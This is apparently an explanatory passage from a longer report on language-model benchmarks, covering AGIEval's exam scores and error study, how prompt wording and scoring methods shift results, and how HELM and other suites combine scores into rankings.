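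| Gaokao physics | 71 | 94 | 29.5 | 45.5 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 65 | 85 | 33.7 | 44.7 |
| Gaokao mathematics, multiple choice | 73 | 96 | 33.3 | 50.7 |
| Gaokao mathematics, fill-in | 73 | 96 | 5.1 | 15.3 |

The published averages are 58.4 for GPT-4, 43.2 for ChatGPT and 37.4 for text-davinci-003, compared with 67 for average test-takers and 91 for top ones. GPT-4's 58.4 includes an extra run of the SAT English test without its reading passages. Excluding that run, GPT-4 averages 60.0 on the 20 tasks.

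Taken at face value, the scores put GPT-4 above the average test-taker on nine tasks and above the top test-taker on two, SAT mathematics and Gaokao English. Its lead over the average on SAT mathematics was 29 points, which no reasonable change to the human figure would reverse. Its lead in biology was about four points, which could be due to chance because the test had only 210 questions. Zhong and colleagues also report that GPT-4 surpassed average human performance in mathematics competitions, but that claim compares its score of 47.7 on MATH with a doubtful human figure of 40.

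The lawyer exam scores in the table are also hard to interpret, because some questions in that version had more than one correct answer. A guesser would have scored below the 25% expected with four options, so ChatGPT's score of about 20 on both parts may not be worse than guessing.

ChatGPT also outscored Vicuna on AGIEval. Vicuna is a small open model whose developers had advertised it as reaching over 90% of ChatGPT's quality. With the same prompting, Vicuna averaged 27.6 over the 20 tasks and ChatGPT averaged 43.1.

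#### How an LSAT average hides a weak section

Zhong and colleagues report that GPT-4 did better than the average person on the LSAT. Its three section scores were 80.6 in logical reasoning, 85.1 in reading comprehension and 34.4 in analytical reasoning:

(80.6 + 85.1 + 34.4) / 3 = 66.7

This is well above the human score of 56. If every question counts equally, GPT-4 scores about 71, because logical reasoning, a section it does well on, makes up 510 of the 1,000 questions.

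GPT-4 nevertheless did very poorly on the logic puzzles, scoring 34.4%. LSAT questions have five options, so guessing scores 20% on average. A candidate who solved 18% of the puzzles and guessed at the rest would be expected to match GPT-4's score. ChatGPT scored 22.6%, hardly better than guessing.

A law school can use a candidate's total because people who score well on one section tend to do reasonably well on the others. A person with GPT-4's total could probably solve many of the puzzles, but GPT-4 mostly couldn't, so its total can't support the same conclusions as an equal total from a person. How far GPT-4 trailed people on the puzzles is unknown because AGIEval's human score of 56 covers the whole exam.

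### The study of wrong answers

To find out why models failed, Zhong and colleagues took questions that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly, 100 per task by their account. PhD students and professional researchers read the model's explanation and gave it a 1 or a 0 for each of four abilities:

- **Understanding** meant grasping what the question and its context said.
- **Knowledge** meant recalling the right facts or formulas.
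- **Reasoning** meant taking correct steps towards a solution.
- **Calculation** meant getting the arithmetic or algebra right.

They skipped abilities that a task doesn't need, such as calculation in a reading test.

ChatGPT usually understood the questions it got wrong. Reasoning was its weakest ability, especially in LSAT puzzles, civil service logic and physics. It often lacked specialist knowledge in law, biology and physics. It calculated better in mathematics than in chemistry and biology, where it had to substitute chemical elements for variables.

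In one LSAT puzzle, if Myers is on a team, neither Ortega nor Paine can be on it. ChatGPT rejected a team of Ortega, Paine, Thomson and Zayre for breaking this rule, although Myers was not on it. In a biology question about labelled amino acids, it reasoned as if the label were on tRNA, the molecule that carries them.

The sample cannot have contained 100 errors from every task, because ChatGPT's scores imply only about 46 wrong answers in SAT English, 48 in Gaokao English, 64 in SAT mathematics and 88 in Gaokao geography.

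The four categories also overlap. In another puzzle, Julio and Kevin both lead morning sessions, and Kevin and Rebecca must lead sessions on the same day. ChatGPT concluded that Rebecca also leads a morning session. Zhong and colleagues attribute this error to a lack of common-sense knowledge about mornings and days, but it could just as well be faulty logic.

A sample of errors can show what tends to go wrong when a model fails, but not how often the model makes each kind of mistake. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong on one exam, with faulty reasoning in 15 of those errors, and 80 of 100 wrong on another, with faulty reasoning in 40. Its reasoning looks worse on the first exam because faulty reasoning appears in 75% of the errors there and 50% on the second, even though it failed on fewer questions in the first. The researchers also did not examine any correct answers, some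 of which could have followed from bad reasoning. To compare abilities across exams, they would have needed to mark a random sample of all answers.

### The 2023 and 2024 versions of the paper

Zhong and colleagues published a shorter version of their paper in June 2024 at NAACL, a conference on language processing. The models and scores are the same, so the results are no more recent.

In the 2024 version, Zhong and colleagues better document where the questions came from. They name their sources for the Gaokao and the SAT, and describe how they removed duplicates and had experts check the mathematical formulas. They also add a small test of GPT-4 on Gaokao questions from 2022, which came out after the model's training data ended.

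The 2024 version explains the human scores less well than the 2023 version, which defined "top" as the best 10% on the lawyer exam and the best 1% on the other exams. The 2024 version mentions only the 1%, so anyone checking the human comparison needs the 2023 version. The 2024 version also drops the SAT run without passages from the results table but keeps the average of 58.4, which no longer matches the 20 scores above it.

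### Scores since 2023

After the paper came out, Zhong and colleagues released version 1.1, which added 2023 Gaokao questions in chemistry, biology and physics and made sure that every multiple-choice question has a single correct answer. Scores on this version are therefore not strictly comparable with GPT-4's 58.4.

By November 2024, the AGIEval leaderboard listed OpenAI's GPT-4o at 62.3 without solved examples and 69.0 with a few. With examples, it scored 71.4 on the English part and 71.9 on the Chinese part. Both scores are higher than the overall 69.0 because the two parts contain only multiple-choice tasks, while the overall figure includes the fill-in mathematics.

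More recent scores come from developers who test raw models, before any training to follow instructions:

| Raw model | Tested by | Part of AGIEval | Solved examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, June 2026 | Not stated | None | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, June 2026 | Not stated | None | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, September 2026 | Not stated | 3 to 5 | 84.4 |
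| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek, September 2026 | Not stated | 3 to 5 | 83.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, June 2026 | English | 3 or 5 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Nvidia, June 2026 | English | 3 or 5 | 70.1 |

The DeepSeek figures come from the Chinese developer's reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and the Nvidia figures come from *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). If the human scores were reliable, the best of these raw models would score well above the average test-taker's 67 but below the top test-taker's 91.

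The table also shows how much a score depends on who runs the test. DeepSeek reports 80.1 for one version of its V3.2 model, while Nvidia reports 70.1 for a closely related version. Nvidia used only the English tasks and prompted the model differently, so Nemotron's 78.7 should be compared with Nvidia's other figures and not with DeepSeek's. The ten-point gap doesn't mean that either company made a mistake.

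Developers still use AGIEval, but they disagree about what it measures. DeepSeek lists it as a test of world knowledge and Nvidia as a test of general knowledge, while *No Second Run*, a model report from November 2026, lists its English part under reasoning. Each label fits some of the tasks, since the lawyer exam depends heavily on knowledge and the LSAT puzzles require almost none. A single average score therefore cannot show whether a model has improved in knowledge or in reasoning.

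## How the wording and scoring of a question change the result

A benchmark score depends on how the questions are asked and the answers are marked, as well as on the model. The ten-point gap between DeepSeek's and Nvidia's AGIEval results for closely related models is a small example. In one of HELM's experiments, posing the same multiple-choice questions in a different way changed a model's score by almost 50 points.

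### Joint and separate ways of posing a question

In the joint method, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter. In the separate method, which Brown and colleagues used for GPT-3, the tester pairs the question with one option at a time and compares the probabilities the model gives each one.

The separate method favours common words, because a model gives them a fairly high probability whatever the question. HELM therefore also tried a calibrated version:

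Score of an option = probability of the option after the question / probability of the option on its own

Suppose the model answers the anatomy question about the body's ability to maintain its normal state. In this invented example, it gives "tolerance" a probability of 0.03 after the question and 0.001 on its own, and gives "homeostasis" 0.02 and 0.0001. The plain separate method compares 0.03 with 0.02 and wrongly picks "tolerance". The calibrated method divides each answer's first probability by its second, which gives 30 for "tolerance" and 200 for "homeostasis", so it picks "homeostasis".

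Liang and colleagues compared the three methods on six models. In HellaSwag, each question is the start of a passage, and the options are four possible continuations. Meta's OPT scored 79.1% with the separate method, 54.8% with the calibrated one and 30.2% with the joint one. Guessing would score 25%. All six models did best with the separate method and worst with the joint one. This makes sense, because a raw model is trained to predict how text continues. The joint result alone would suggest that OPT had almost no common sense.

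On OpenBookQA, the choice of method also changed how OPT compared with Anthropic's model:

| Method | OPT | Anthropic's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, calibrated | 58.6% | 55.8% | OPT ahead by 2.8 |
| Separate | 44.6% | 44.4% | OPT ahead by 0.2 |
| Joint | 30.9% | 69.6% | Anthropic ahead by 38.7 |
| Best method for each | 58.6% | 69.6% | Anthropic ahead by 11.0 |

Anthropic had trained its model to follow instructions, while Meta had not done so with OPT, which may be why only Anthropic's model did well when given a list of options. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, the joint method also generally produced the best results for Anthropic's model and the worst for the other five. Since HELM uses the joint method for its main MMLU results, those results probably understate how much knowledge the raw models of 2022 contained.

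### Solved examples and instructions

HELM puts the same solved examples before every question in a scenario, so one unlucky choice of examples can lower a model's score on the whole scenario. To measure this effect, HELM ran each test three times with different examples. For 24 of 28 models, the median gap between the best and worst run was under three points. But on the version of NaturalQuestions that includes a supporting passage, the median gap was 17 points. Davinci, the largest original GPT-3 model, had F1 scores of 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 on that version.

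The team also varied the number of examples from none to 16. The first example clearly helped every model, and some scored zero without it. Further examples brought no consistent gain, except that OPT kept improving on three scenarios. This fits the idea that an example mainly shows a model what form the answer should take. On CNN/DailyMail, however, almost all models summarised better with no example. Liang and colleagues suspect that the dataset's poor reference summaries made the models' output worse.

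Changing the instructions could lower scores more. With one wording, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% on NaturalQuestions, while BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from BigScience, fell from about 60% to 8.5%. Tsinghua's GLM did best on all four scenarios in this test when the prompt introduced the speaker as an expert AI assistant. No wording was best for every model. Liang and colleagues describe their choice of wordings as fairly arbitrary, so the experiment shows that a prompt can drastically lower a score, but not how often this happens.

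### BIG-Bench Hard and written-out reasoning

BIG-bench originally asked models to answer without showing their working. By 2022 the best models had beaten the average human rater on 65% of its tasks, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023). Mirac Suzgun and colleagues wanted to know whether the remaining tasks were beyond the models or whether chain-of-thought prompting would help.

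Suzgun's team made BIG-Bench Hard by filtering the BIG-bench tasks, as Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) describe in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*. The team removed tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores, or a metric other than multiple choice or exact match. It then removed every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, which left 23. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that the benchmark has 6,511 questions, with up to 250 from each task.

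Suzgun's team wrote three solved examples with reasoning for each task. With these in the prompt, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and OpenAI's programming model Codex on 17, according to *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024). Many of the tasks had therefore looked too hard partly because of how testers had prompted the models. Some improvement was likely anyway, because some tasks may have been selected due to an unluckily low score, but chance is unlikely to explain 17 out of 23.

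Codex improved more than PaLM or InstructGPT, mostly on tasks solved by following a procedure, such as working out whether a logical expression is true. It improved little or got worse on ordinary language tasks.

The examples also worked when their reasoning was wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues gave Codex examples with correct final answers but nonsensical steps, such as one stating that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. Average accuracy was almost as high as with valid reasoning, and higher than with no reasoning. They also found mistakes in at least three of Suzgun's original prompts, including one that multiplied −61 by −3 and got 123. The study covers only one model, and it changed the reasoning in the prompt rather than the reasoning the model produced. Codex may have copied the step-by-step format but not the faulty logic.

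In *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the model writes its reasoning as a program, and a computer runs every line it can. If a line calls for judgement, such as deciding whether a remark is sarcastic, the model supplies the result itself. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 84% on BIG-Bench Hard this way, 12 points more than with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on the same questions. Some of the questions are pure arithmetic, such as ((−3 + 5 × 8 × −4) − (9 − 8 × −7)), which a computer evaluates to −228 without error. The 84% therefore reflects the computer's calculations as well as the model's own abilities.

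A high score can also reflect a shortcut. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard, describes a shape-naming task in which three line-drawing commands always meant a triangle.

### Chain-of-thought prompting on AGIEval

For AGIEval, Zhong and colleagues asked the model to think step by step about a question, then gave it the question again with its own explanation and asked for the answer. These are some of GPT-4's zero-shot results, in per cent:

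| Task | Answer only | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| SAT mathematics | 64.6 | 95.0 |
| GRE and GMAT mathematics | 40.6 | 73.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 35.7 | 47.7 |
| Civil service logic, English | 49.3 | 57.8 |
| Civil service logic, Chinese | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| Gaokao biology | 75.7 | 71.9 |
| Gaokao geography | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 53.3 | 44.7 |

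GPT-4 improved on eight of the 20 tasks, got worse on 11 and stayed the same on one. Its average still rose by 3.4 points, but only because of the three English-language mathematics tasks. Its average on the other 17 fell by 0.4 points.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that a bad explanation sometimes led the model to a wrong answer. Writing down intermediate results lets a model solve a mathematics problem in stages, but a question about a Chinese poem has no such results to record. Later evidence from *To CoT or not to CoT?* supports this account. The paper analyses more than 100 others, adds tests of 14 models, and finds large gains from chain-of-thought prompting mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, the method made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign.

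Zhong and colleagues also conclude that chain-of-thought prompting works better in English than in Chinese. The civil service questions, which are the same in both languages, support this less than they seem to. GPT-4 scored almost equally in the two languages with chain-of-thought prompting, and it gained more in English because its answer-only score without examples was unusually low there. That low score may come from trouble with the format, since GPT-4 scored 63.9% in English and 65.0% in Chinese when it saw a few solved examples and gave only answers. Chain-of-thought prompting also raised GPT-4's score on the Gaokao's multiple-choice mathematics from 47.0% to 50.7%, contrary to their general statement that it lowered Chinese mathematics results.

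Solved examples could also lower scores. On competition mathematics, GPT-4's answer-only score fell from 35.7% without examples to 15.1% with them. Zhong and colleagues had to present the examples to GPT-4 as earlier turns in a conversation, and noticed that models had difficulty following the pattern in that format. The lower score therefore probably reflects the set-up rather than a loss of mathematical ability.

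### Three programs for the same MMLU questions

In 2023, users of a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the software. The leaderboard used the Harness, a testing program from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, while Meta had adapted the code of MMLU's creators. Hugging Face ran several models through both programs and through HELM's:

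| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The three prompts differed only slightly. For instance, the Harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The scoring differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters, and HELM checked the letter that the model generated. The Harness compared the probabilities of complete answers, each with the letter and full text of an option.

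LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 6.6 points in HELM and trailed it by 3.9 in the Harness. The Harness lowered the scores of strong models but raised GPT-NeoX from chance level to 33%, so no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into the other. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the Harness to match the original code.

Scores can vary even when testers use the same software. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that small changes to tests such as MMLU can alter how models compare. Developers also often leave out details that others need to repeat a test. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites a Gemini model that scored 71.8% in Google's paper and 65.22% when outside researchers tested it. Both tests gave the model five solved examples.

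Standard software can also have mistakes. On June 3, 2026, Stanford CRFM announced that a bug had affected the first version of HELM Arabic. Some questions in two of its seven benchmarks, ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA, refer to a passage that the software had not sent to the models. Version 2.0.0 fixed this and changed some scores slightly. The original announcement still gives the old results, including the score of 0.786 for the best model with public weights.

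Omitting the reading passages from AGIEval's SAT English test lowered GPT-4's score from 88.8% to 51.0%. The small changes in HELM Arabic therefore suggest that the bug affected few questions, or that models could answer many of the affected questions without the passage. HELM publishes every prompt, so outsiders can look for such errors.

### One standard prompt or each model's best prompt

Liang and colleagues chose simple, general prompts for HELM to encourage developers to build models that respond well to plain language, rather than models that need specially worded prompts. A standard prompt also makes it harder to favour one model, since a developer could otherwise try hundreds of prompts on its own model and only one on a competitor's.

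However, the OpenBookQA results show that identical conditions can suit one model far better than another, and Liang and colleagues themselves question whether such a comparison is fair. A business that relies on a model will look for a prompt that works, so a score from a bad prompt is of little use to it.

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the prompt changes HELM's results. They tested six models on seven benchmarks, first with HELM's usual prompt, which had no solved examples and no request for reasoning, and then with four alternatives. One kept HELM's instruction but changed the format, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the last two used software that searches for good examples or instructions. With the best prompt for each model, average accuracy rose by 6 points, and the ranking changed on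 five of the seven benchmarks.

Some changes in rank were large. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead. Other changes could be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook o3 Mini on MMLU-Pro, but the gaps before and after were 0.8 and 2.2 points, and each score had a margin of error of about three points. Choosing the highest of several scores also exaggerates the gain a little, because the highest score is often partly due to luck.

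Most of the improvement came from letting the models reason. Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% in the new format, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% with the automatic searches. A single published prompt that allows reasoning may therefore be a sensible compromise, since it gets most of the benefit of a tailored one and keeps the comparison simple. A tester with more resources could also report each model's best result.

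HELM Arabic, by contrast, switched off the separate thinking stage in models where this was possible and excluded models that always use one. This makes the conditions more uniform, but the leaderboard doesn't show how well those models do when they are allowed to think.

### How far newer models depend on the prompt

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that average scores have become much steadier, as long as the scoring accepts a right answer in any form. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompts on each of six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when a program compared the probabilities of the options. When the model wrote out its answers and another language model marked them, the standard deviation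 fell to half a point.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. On MATH, where the marking program already recognised equivalent ways of writing an answer, the ranking of the models was almost as stable with that program as with a language model doing the marking. Yet a model's average score can stay the same while it gets different questions right. In their check by human markers, only 52% of the questions sampled from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 prompts.

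Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, tested how rewording individual problems affects whether models solve them. They used one language model to reword each problem about 20 times, for example more politely or as if for a chef, and another to check that the answer was still the same. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of GSM8K problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. Across eight open models and three benchmarks, the gap between these last two scores averaged 74.7 percentage points.

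That figure is easy to misread, because no single rewording lowers a score by anything like 75 points. If a model had a 95.5% chance of solving each of 21 versions, and its mistakes were independent, it would solve all 21 only 38% of the time:

0.955²¹ ≈ 0.38

This is only an illustration, since real mistakes cluster on the harder problems, but it shows how a strict measure turns occasional errors into a very low score. Faulty rewordings also lower the score, because a single one is enough to make a model fail a problem. Thakur and colleagues tried using other language models to write, check and mark the problems, with no people checking the results. The average share of problems that a model solved in the original wording but failed in at least one other then fell from 46% to between 34% and 36%.

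Reasoning models seem to depend less on the prompt. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight such models 1,037 LSAT questions with three kinds of prompt: a plain question, detailed instructions to act as an expert LSAT teacher, and an instruction to reply with one letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a prompt to help, though a bad one could still have lowered them. The scores of a much weaker model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, also varied little, from 56.6% to 57.9%.

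Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking earned the perfect score in the paper's title on a separate exam of 77 questions when given the plain question, but it missed three when told to reply with only a letter. That difference could easily be chance. Switching off the thinking stage had a clearer effect, lowering the accuracy of leading models by up to eight points.

Other common prompting techniques now add little, because developers have trained models to do the same things unprompted. In *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues found that asking reasoning models to think step by step barely improved their answers and took 20% to 80% longer. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues found that strong models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 no longer did better at mathematical reasoning when given worked examples than when simply asked to reason.

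The choice between joint and separate questions can still decide a result, at least for smaller languages. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025) describes a Finnish test suite on which instruction-trained models often did slightly better with the joint method. In one comparison, however, four models scored well above 60% with separate questions and close to chance with joint ones. Prompts also matter for tasks without a fixed answer, but usually less than the model does. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) reports this pattern for 58 prompts tried on six models that judged the quality of academic research.

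## How many scores are combined into one ranking

HELM, BIG-bench and AGIEval each have a rule for combining a model's scores on many tests into one figure. The choice of rule can determine which model ranks first.

### The three rules

AGIEval uses the plain average:

Average = sum of the model's scores / number of tasks

AGIEval's average counts all 20 tasks equally, so the nine Gaokao tasks make up 45% of the result and the combined GRE and GMAT task makes up 5%. This weighting hardly affected GPT-4's average, which was 60.0 and would have been 60.6 if scores had first been averaged within each of the seven exam groups.

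A plain average ignores guessing, so it treats 55% on four-option questions as equal to 55% on questions without options. BIG-bench therefore rescales each task before averaging:

Normalised score = 100 × (score − low score) / (high score − low score)

The low score is normally what guessing would earn, and the high score stands for very good performance. With four options and a high score of 100, a result of 55% becomes:

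100 × (55 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 40

A model that does worse than chance gets a negative score. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes a similar adjustment for the company's Open LLM Leaderboard.

Normalising can reverse the order of two models. Suppose model X scores 75% on a two-option test and 40% on a test with free answers, while model Y scores 65% and 52%. Y has the higher plain average, 58.5 to 57.5. After normalising, the two-option scores become 50 for X and 30 for Y, and X leads by 45 to 41. Ten points on the two-option test now count as 20, because chance is 50% and only 50 points separate it from a perfect score.

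HELM had a harder problem, since its accuracy scores for different tasks are not on comparable scales. The original suite therefore ignored the size of the scores and counted wins:

Mean win rate = average over all scenarios of (other models with a lower score / all other models)

A model that beats 20 of the 25 other models on one scenario and 10 of 25 on another has win rates of 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6. A win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by 40 points.

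Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, give the exact definition of the win rate. HELM first averages a model's scores over the datasets in each scenario, and it leaves scenarios without a score out of the model's average. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, divide by the total number of models, including the one being scored. This makes every win rate slightly lower but doesn't affect the order.

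### How a weak model can change the leader

Suppose three models take five tests:

| Model | Score on each of tests 1 to 3 | Score on each of tests 4 and 5 | Plain average | Mean win rate | Mean win rate without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 64 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 66 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 56 | 0.2 | – |

A beats both other models on three tests and neither on the other two, so its mean win rate is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 0.6. B beats only C on three tests and both models on two, so its mean win rate is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 0.7. If C is removed from the leaderboard, A wins three of its five comparisons with B and leads by 0.6 to 0.4, even though neither model's answers have changed.

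Adding C changes the order because B beats C more often than A does. A beats B on three of the five tests and loses on two. But B beats C on all five, while A beats C on only three. With C included, B wins seven of its ten comparisons and A wins six.

C adds some information, because its scores show that A did badly enough on tests 4 and 5 to lose even to a weak model. But the comparison between A and B then depends on which other models someone happened to test.

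In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that voting systems cannot avoid problems of this kind. Zhang and Hardt apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. With at least three models and three tests, no rule that uses only each test's ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of rankings the tests might produce.
- If every test puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
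- No single test determines the overall ranking by itself.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two.

HELM's mean win rate meets the first three conditions, so by the theorem it must fail the fourth. When all the tests rank the models in the same order, any sensible rule will produce that order, so the theorem doesn't imply that every ranking is arbitrary.

The plain average avoids the problem because it uses the size of the scores as well as their order. B leads A by 66 to 64 whether or not C is present. But the average treats a point on one test as equal to a point on any other, and it still depends on the choice of tests. Adding a sixth test on which the models score the same as on each of the first three would leave A and B tied at 66.7, and a seventh such test would put A ahead.

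Perlitz and colleagues found that the two leading models in HELM's results, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Cohere's largest model, changed places depending on whether the comparison included a medium-sized Cohere model. They expect such reversals to be common, because developers often release one model in several sizes. The largest version tends to beat the smaller versions on every test, while competing models beat them on only some. A developer could also raise a model's rank by submitting many copies of it, each with one extra mistake per scenario, although Perlitz and colleagues don't expect anyone to do this.

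Missing results can also change the ranking. Suppose one model has win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three scenarios, and another has 0.8 on all three. The second model has the higher mean, 0.8 to 0.6, but if the first model has no result for its worst scenario, its mean rises to 0.9 and it ranks first. HELM's 2022 results had few gaps, which limited this effect but did not remove it.

### Diversity and stability

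Arrow's theorem shows that reversals are possible, but not how large or common they are. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured two properties of 18 existing suites. The first, diversity, is how much the tests disagree about the order of the models:

Diversity = 1 − 12S / (n² × (m³ − m))

Here n is the number of tests and m is the number of models. Each model's rank total is the sum of its ranks over all the tests, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. In the example with A, B and C, the rank totals are 9, 8 and 13, with an average of 10, so S is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and diversity is 1 − 168/600 = 0.72. A diversity of 0 means that all the tests rank the models identically, and values near 1 mean that the rankings are close to random.

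The second property, sensitivity, is how much the overall ranking can shift after changes that should not matter. For suites that use win rates, such as HELM, Zhang and Hardt took the top 20% of models and searched for the group of weaker models that would most change the order of those top models.

For suites that use averages, they simulated replacing some of the correct answers in a test with random ones. This moves all the models' scores on that test towards chance without changing their order. The gaps between models shrink, so the test has less influence on the average.

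The resulting movement was measured as the share of model pairs that change order and as the largest move by any one model, expressed as a fraction of the maximum possible. With 13 models, a largest move of 0.5 means that some model rises or falls six places.

The seven suites that average their scores were GLUE, SuperGLUE, MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, the Open LLM Leaderboard, a suite for text representations and one for images. The 11 that use win rates were HELM's accuracy, fairness and robustness rankings, seven rankings from a related suite for image generators, and one for programming. Zhang and Hardt also created two artificial suites as extremes, one that repeats a single test 100 times and one with random scores.

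More diverse suites were more sensitive. The figures they report for three of the suites with averages illustrate the range:

| Suite | Diversity | Share of pairs that change order | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

Across the suites that use averages, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of model pairs that changed order and at 0.77 with the largest move in the ranking. The correlations were lower for suites that use win rates, at 0.61 and 0.50. Zhang and Hardt suggest that missing scores may have contributed to the lower correlations, because they had to estimate some HELM results to calculate diversity. In more than half of the suites that use win rates, at least one model could move half or more of the possible distance in the ranking.

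These are worst cases, found by a program that searched for the most disruptive change. For suites that average their scores, the changes were also extreme, since the program could leave 1% or less of a test's correct answers intact. That is almost the same as deleting the test, which few people would call irrelevant. When at least half of the answers had to stay intact, the share of pairs that changed order on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 0.54 to 0.13, although one model could still move 45% of the possible distance.

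The trade-off is also partly a matter of logic, because changing the tests' weights can alter the ranking when the tests disagree but not when they all agree. A stable ranking is therefore not necessarily a sign of a good suite, and the most stable suite in the study was one test repeated 100 times. Suite designers can calculate both properties with *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that accompanies the study.

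### Which of HELM's choices moved its ranking

Perlitz and colleagues at IBM studied how HELM's ranking would have changed if its makers had made different but equally reasonable choices. They used the results of 37 models on the 16 core scenarios, which contain 40 datasets and about 65,000 questions.

To test the choice of scenarios, they drew 16 scenarios at random from the original 16, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again. They did this 1,000 times and measured how similar each new ranking was to the original. Their reliability measure, Decision Impact on Reliability, is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that similarity. They tested the choice of datasets and questions in the same way, and checked three results each time: the full ranking, the mean win rates, and whether the top two models changed places. For the last check, they removed the top model and tested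 the new top two, several times over, so that the result would not depend on a single pair.

The choice of questions had little effect on the full ranking or the win rates, but the choice of scenarios and datasets had a large effect. Even with every question included, HELM could not reliably identify the best model, and Perlitz and colleagues conclude that "discussing the top model is pointless". Neighbouring models often changed places. A quarter of the questions was enough to keep the average chance of a switch below 5% for models two places apart, and a hundredth was enough for models much further apart.

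Grouping datasets into scenarios made the ranking less reliable. When Perlitz and colleagues counted each dataset separately, the chance that the top two models would change places fell from 22% to 14%. They also found that datasets in the same scenario did not rank models more similarly than datasets in different scenarios, so they saw little reason to group them.

Counting datasets separately changes what the ranking measures. If RAFT's 11 parts counted separately, they could make up more than a quarter of the total weight. The resulting ranking may be more reliable, but it would be a strange measure of general ability.

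The experiment also assumes, as Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge, that HELM's scenarios are like a random sample from a larger set of possible scenarios. But HELM's makers chose the scenarios deliberately to cover different tasks, and a random draw with repeats contains only about ten different scenarios on average. Some of the instability may therefore come from draws that cover fewer tasks than a sensible designer would accept.

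### How far the cost can fall

Perlitz and colleagues report that testing one model on a suite such as HELM can cost more than $10,000 or take over 4,000 GPU hours. Their results suggest that it is better to save money by asking fewer questions than by dropping datasets. They criticise BIG-bench Lite for dropping datasets, and their criticism fits Ye and colleagues' finding that Lite was a poor guide to the full suite.

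HELM repeated every question with three sets of solved examples. With the same amount of computation, a tester could ask three times as many questions and vary the examples between them. Perlitz and colleagues found that mixing questions and examples at random made the results more reliable, and could save more than half of the computation with no loss of reliability.

A procedure called Flash-HELM combines these ideas. It first tests a new model on a sample of 20 questions and estimates its rank. If the model is clearly near the bottom, testing stops. As long as the model might still belong in a higher group, the sample grows to 50 questions, then 200, then 1,000 and finally the full set. A rank between second and fourth has to be accurate to within one place, while a rank of 20th or lower can be off by up to four places.

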